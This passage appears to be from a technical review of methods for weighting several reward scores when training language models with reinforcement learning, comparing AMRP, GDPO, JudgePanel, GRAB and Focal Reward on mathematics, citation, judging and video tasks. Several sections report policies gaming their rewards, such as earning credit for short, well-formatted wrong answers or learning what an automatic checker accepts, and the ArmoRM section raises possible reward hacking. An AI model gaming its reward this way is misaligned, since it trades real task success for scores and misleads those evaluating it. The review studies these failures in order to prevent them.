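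Suppose the mean score is 0.3 for correctness and 0.9 for both format and length, none of the means is changing, and all three scores vary as pass-or-fail scores do. Then S is 2.13 for correctness and 0.31 for the other two, V is 2.53 for correctness and 1.33 for the other two, and P is the same for all three. The weights are about 2.6 for correctness and 0.2 each for format and length, so a short, correctly formatted wrong answer now earns about 0.4.

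The table averages results over three sets of test problems (MATH-500, AMC and AIME), on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Correctness | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| GRPO, double weight on correctness | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| GRPO, AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
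| PPO, equal weights | 54.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 |

Training with GRPO and equal weights made the model much worse at mathematics, while AMRP made it better. AMRP also beat two simpler rules from an earlier method, DRBO. Raising the weight of the lowest score gave a correctness of 43.5, and raising the weight of the fastest-improving score gave 51.2.

The experiment doesn't show whether the weights need to change during training or whether correctness just needed a much larger weight from the start. The largest fixed weight that Yuan and colleagues tried for correctness was twice the weight of each of the other scores. At that ratio, a wrong answer that passes on format and length still ties with a correct one that fails on both. In the example above, AMRP gives correctness about 13 times the weight of each of the other scores. Yuan and colleagues didn't test a fixed ratio of 13 to 1, though in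 Jang and colleagues' experiments with GDPO, a ratio of 25 to 1 nearly prevented the loss of accuracy.

Equal weights didn't always lead to collapse. The outcome also depended heavily on the algorithm: with equal weights, correctness fell by 18 points under GRPO but by only 3.4 under GDPO and 1.6 under PPO. It depended on the model too. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, which started with a correctness of only 8.5, improved to 15.9 under GRPO with equal weights and to 18.6 with AMRP.

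AMRP's advantage over the untrained model is less certain than its advantage over equal weights. Most of the results come from single training runs. AIME has only 30 distinct problems, so the rise from 26.0 to 32.0 on it amounts to about two problems. The default settings also gave the best average of the 12 tested. The worst settings averaged 54.5, far above equal weights but slightly below the untrained model.

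AMRP had a lower unweighted average across the three scores than equal weights did, 66.8 to 75.4. It looks better only because correctness matters more than format, and the developer could have built that judgement into the weights from the start. AMRP does let the developer set such priorities through fixed multipliers. Without them, it prioritizes the lowest score, so a low score that no policy can improve would keep a high weight for the whole run.

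The same problem appeared in a second experiment, where the policy answered questions from three retrieved passages and its reward added a correctness score to a citation score. On 200 held-out questions from the ELI5 dataset, equal weights raised Llama 3.1 8B's citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered its correctness score from 21.7 to 14.8. In one response, the policy cited a document containing the right answer, a man's name, but described a government department and never gave the name. AMRP raised correctness to 65.3 and citations to 77.0. The gain in correctness is surprisingly large, since the same method raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score only from 22.2 to 23.5. The test used the same automatic checker as the training reward, so the Llama policy may have partly learned what the checker accepts.

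### Normalising the total or each score

GRPO standardises the weighted total within each group, whereas GDPO, a 2026 variant, standardises each attribute's scores separately before adding them. GDPO also standardises the sums over the whole batch of prompts, which rescales them but hardly affects the order within a group. In both methods, the result is called the advantage, and it determines how much training raises or lowers each response's probability.

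The two can disagree about which responses to encourage. Suppose a policy writes four answers to a problem, and the reward gives equal weights to correctness and conciseness:

| Answer | Correctness | Conciseness | GRPO advantage | GDPO sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | +0.88 | −0.41 |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | +1.10 | +1.00 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | −1.10 | −1.00 |
| D | 0 | 1.0 | −0.88 | +0.41 |

GRPO makes both correct answers more likely. GDPO makes the longer correct answer, A, less likely and the short wrong answer, D, more likely. Conciseness varies by only 0.2 in this group, but GDPO divides it by its small standard deviation (0.07), which makes it count as much as correctness. The developer would have to give correctness a weight above 1.41 to put A ahead of D again.

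GDPO can preserve differences between groups that GRPO removes. Suppose the better answer in one pair wins on correctness and ties on format, while the better answer in another pair wins on both. GRPO standardises the totals within each pair, 0 and 1 in the first and 0 and 2 in the second, so both winners get an advantage of +1. GDPO sums the separately standardised scores, which gives +1 for the first winner and +2 for the second. The second winner's advantage is still twice the first's after GDPO standardises across the batch.

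GDPO did better than GRPO in three direct comparisons with fixed weights. In the mathematics experiment above, it scored 52.5 for correctness against GRPO's 37.5. The other two comparisons, described below, involve a judge model and a video model. But accuracy collapsed in Jang and colleagues' work when they used GDPO with equal weights. The design of the length score may explain the difference. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, every answer under 2,800 tokens gets the same length score, so in many groups the score doesn't vary and has no effect. Jang and colleagues' conciseness score differs between almost any two answers, and GDPO magnifies those differences, as in the table.

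Under GRPO, an attribute's influence depends on its weight and how much its scores vary, while under GDPO it depends only on the weight, as long as the scores vary at all. A developer who switches from GRPO to GDPO therefore has to choose the weights again.

### Weights that follow a target

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, used GDPO to train Qwen3-14B to judge other models' answers. The policy writes out a discussion between several imagined evaluators, then gives a verdict on which of two answers is better. Its reward combines four scores, for outcome, discussion quality, efficiency and format. The outcome score gives partial credit. For example, a wrong verdict earns 0.7 if most of the evaluators were right just before it, and 0.5 if only the initial majority was right.

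Their observation was that the scores improve at different speeds. Format levelled off after about 50 steps, while the others were still improving. Each score k therefore has a target, ρₖ, and every five steps the method compares the target with the average score in the current batch, R̄ₖ:

δₖ = ρₖ − R̄ₖ

target weight = wₖ × (1 + 0.5 δₖ) if the score is below its target, or wₖ × (1 + 0.1 δₖ) if it is at or above it

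new wₖ = 0.3 × wₖ + 0.7 × target weight

The target weight must stay between 3 and 10 for the outcome and between 1 and 4 for the others.

The outcome starts with a weight of 5 and a target average of 0.95. If its average is 0.75, δ is 0.2, the target weight is 5.5 and the new weight is 5.35. If the average stayed at 0.75, the weight would reach about 9.8 after ten updates, or 50 steps.

The format score's weight starts at 2, and its target is 0.99. The score can't exceed 1, so δ can't fall below −0.01, and an update can lower the weight by at most 0.07%. Halving it would take almost 1,000 updates. The stated aim is to move weight away from scores that have levelled off, but with these settings nearly all the change comes from raising the weights of scores below their targets. A weight can rise even if its score can't improve. For example, a correct verdict can have an efficiency score as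 low as 0.3 when the discussion didn't help, so the efficiency target of 0.85 may be out of reach on difficult pairs. The efficiency weight would then climb to 4 and stay there.

Qian and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive weights under both algorithms. RM-Bench, the second benchmark in the table, tests whether a judge detects subtle differences in content.

| Algorithm | RewardBench, fixed | RewardBench, adaptive | RM-Bench, fixed | RM-Bench, adaptive |
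|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 87.45 | 89.98 | 83.98 | 85.64 |
| GDPO | 89.74 | 91.33 | 84.98 | 87.54 |

Adaptive weights added 1.6 to 2.6 points in every comparison. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained only to imitate example discussions scored 89.53 on RewardBench and 83.77 on RM-Bench. Training with fixed weights barely improved on those scores, and the GRPO version scored lower on RewardBench. These benchmarks measure the trained policy's own judgements, so they are a more independent test than the scores it was trained on.

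As with AMRP, there is no comparison with a run that fixes the weights at the values the adaptive method settles on. If the outcome's weight soon rises towards 10, a developer might get much of the gain by starting it there. The paper doesn't report how much the results vary over repeated runs. Its text also gives the loss from fixing the weights as 1.73 and 2.30 points, while its table implies 1.59 and 2.56, a small discrepancy that matters because the gains are also small.

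### Weights calculated for each group of responses

AMRP and JudgePanel use the same weights for every prompt in a batch. Group-Relative Advantage Balancing (GRAB) instead calculates new weights for every group of responses. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) developed it in *When Rewards Disagree* for a model that answers questions about videos. The model must list a video's events in a set format, reason about them, and then answer. Longer lists can help it find the right moment but use more tokens. The reward combines a format score, a task score, and a length score that starts to fall at 1,596 tokens.

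GRAB standardises each score within the group and measures the correlations between them, which form a matrix C. It then looks for weights α that are not negative, add up to 1, and minimise

αᵀ C α

This quantity is the variance of the weighted sum of standardised scores. Two scores that rank the responses alike share their weight, because each adds little to the other. A score that ranks the responses differently gets more weight, because it offsets some of the others' variation. If format and task have a correlation of 0.6, and length has a correlation of −0.3 with both, the solution gives 0.27 each to format and task and 0.46 to length. GRAB subtracts the group mean from each original score without dividing by the standard deviation, then applies these weights and standardises the total.

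The calculation doesn't include how much the developer cares about each score. In the example, length gets the most weight only because it conflicts with the other scores. When only two scores vary within a group, each always gets half the weight, and the result is the same as GRPO's with equal weights. GRAB can therefore differ from equal-weight GRPO only in groups where all three scores vary.

Li and colleagues also ran one of the few published sweeps of fixed weights in policy training. The accuracy column below is the share of queries for which the intersection of the predicted and true time spans was at least 30% of their union. The test set, Charades-TimeLens, has 3,363 queries about short videos of daily life.

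| Weights on format, task and length | Accuracy (%) | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | 62.4 | 1,180 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 63.2 | 931 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 59.8 | 846 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 57.5 | 468 |
| GRAB | 63.7 | 579 |

Changing the fixed weights changed accuracy by almost six points and output length by a factor of 2.5. The best fixed setting came within 0.5 points of GRAB's accuracy. Each figure is an average over three training runs with standard deviations of about 0.3, so this gap is weak evidence of a real difference. The difference in length is clear, since GRAB's outputs were 38% shorter and lengths varied by only 9 to 14 tokens between runs. With equal weights, GDPO reached an accuracy of 61.2 with 770 tokens, better than GRPO in both accuracy and length.

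A fixed setting between the second and fourth rows might have matched GRAB's length and lost less accuracy than the table suggests. A straight line between those rows gives an accuracy of about 58.9 at 579 tokens, almost five points below GRAB, but the true accuracy may be above that line, and nobody tested a setting that would show it. The 1, 1, 1 row doesn't show it either, because it changes the balance between format and task as well as the weight on length.

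A second baseline kept the tuned weights on format and task and adjusted a single weight on length during training, much as Safe RLHF adjusts its penalty on harm. Li and colleagues tuned it to end at nearly the same length as GRAB. It reached 62.1 with 556 tokens, and it was less accurate than GRAB on all nine measures across four benchmarks. So GRAB's result doesn't come merely from finding a better overall trade-off between accuracy and length. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to using the same weight for all groups of responses, when only some groups can be shortened safely.

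GRAB beat the best fixed weights on seven of the nine measures, with 13% to 39% fewer tokens. It scored slightly lower on VideoMME, a test of general video understanding (67.7 versus 68.0), and on questions about first-person video (66.4 versus 67.2). GRAB mainly saves the effort of searching for good fixed weights, since testing each setting takes a full training run. Its own calculation takes about a millisecond in a step that lasts three and a half minutes.

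### Moving weight to unmet criteria

Open-ended requests often come with a rubric, a list of criteria such as "written in the first person" or "explains the main risk". An AI judge scores each response on each criterion, and a polished response can still get a high combined score while missing the most important one. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by shifting weight towards the criteria that even the best current responses fail to meet.

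For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses, and the method first scores them with ordinary weights. It then averages the scores on each criterion, counting the higher-reward responses more heavily, and divides by the maximum score. The result, Pₖ, runs from 0 for a criterion that nothing satisfies to 1 for one that is fully met. The new weight is proportional to

wₖ × (1 − Pₖ)²

and the method rescales the weights to keep their original total. (A small constant stops any weight from reaching zero.)

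Suppose three criteria start with equal weights of 1, and their values of P are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. The squared terms are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.36, so the new weights are about 0.08, 0.08 and 2.84. Response A scores 9.5, 9.5 and 3 out of 10, and Response B scores 8.5, 8.5 and 4.5. A leads 22.0 to 21.5 under equal weights, but B leads 14.1 to 10.0 under the new ones. Each response's final reward depends on how many of the other seven it beats, with extra credit for clear wins.

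These weights differ between prompts, as a gating network's do, but they also depend on what the policy currently writes. The same prompt can get different weights later in training, once the policy has learned to meet the third criterion.

Huang and colleagues compared the method with four fixed rules. Two use fixed weights, one with equal weights and the other with weights from GPT-4o. "Veto" makes meeting certain hard rules a precondition, and "lowest score" focuses the reward on the worst criterion. The table shows averages over six benchmarks covering chat, writing, emotional intelligence, science and health.

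| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Lowest score | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o's weights | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Focal Reward from equal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |
| Focal Reward from GPT-4o's weights | 45.3 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

Focal Reward beat the best fixed rule by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average. Starting from GPT-4o's weights, it beat every fixed rule on all six benchmarks for all three models. Starting from equal weights, it did so in 17 of the 18 cases. The two rules that limit how far a high score can make up for a low one averaged three to five points below a plain weighted sum.

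Focal Reward improved scores on hard criteria more than fixed weights did, as it was designed to. For Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts, the average score on criteria that were hard for the untrained model rose from 3.24 to 5.24 with fixed weights and to 5.71 with Focal Reward. On easy criteria, the two methods scored almost the same, at 9.51 and 9.50. Focal Reward's responses were also about 20% shorter.

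This experiment includes part of the comparison that AMRP and JudgePanel lack. Huang and colleagues calculated the new weights once, at the start, and froze them. With frozen weights, the average over the four general benchmarks fell from 48.6 to 46.0, no better than the 46.1 from equal weights. The gain therefore came from updating the weights during training, at least for this model. Weights frozen later might have done better, but that would require knowing in advance which criteria the policy would struggle with.

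None of these methods can distinguish a neglected score from an inaccurate one. If a judge misreads a criterion and marks good responses down, P stays low and the misjudged criterion gets more weight. Yuan and colleagues make the same point about AMRP, which balances the scores it receives without checking whether they are accurate.

### ArmoRM's attribute scores without its gate

Yuan and colleagues also trained policies on ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. They used HelpSteer2's prompts and compared equal weights with AMRP. The table gives the average of the three scores, from 0 to 100, on held-out prompts from AlpacaEval, Arena Hard and MT-Bench.

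| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | 77.8 |
| Equal weights | 78.9 | 81.0 |
| AMRP | 79.5 | 81.6 |

No policy collapsed here, and changing the weights during training added only about half a point. The three scores tend to rise together, so a policy can't easily raise one by lowering another. HelpSteer2's own policies, trained on fixed weights for the same three attributes, didn't collapse either. The danger in the mathematics experiment came from scores that a policy could raise without solving the problem.

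The 21-point gain for Qwen3-4B is hard to interpret, because ArmoRM provided both the training reward and the test scores. Yuan and colleagues used prompts from the three benchmarks but not the benchmarks' usual judges. Some of the gain could be reward hacking, and one couldn't tell from these figures.

The experiment also leaves out ArmoRM's gating network, which sets the weights for each prompt. The GRAB, JudgePanel and Focal Reward experiments also trained their policies without a gating network, so none of this work shows whether ArmoRM's 4.1-point advantage in ranking leads to better policies.

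ArmoRM's gate shifts the level of rewards between prompts. In theory, these shifts would disappear under GRPO, which subtracts the mean reward of each prompt's group of responses. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so only the ratios between the gate's weights would matter. A gate would therefore cause fewer problems in GRPO training than in filtering a dataset.

But a gate that takes only the prompt as input wouldn't respond to a collapse. If it weighted correctness, format and length equally for a mathematics prompt, it would use the same weights at step 40 as at step 35, even if many more answers had become short and wrong. It could prevent the collapse only by giving correctness enough weight from the start. It might not learn to do this, because it learns its weights from preference pairs written by other models, and the shortcut may never appear in them.

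A direct test would be to train two policies from the same starting model on the same 19 attribute scores, one with the scores combined by ArmoRM's gate and the other with them combined by the fitted fixed weights. People would then compare the two policies' answers at equal distances from the starting model.
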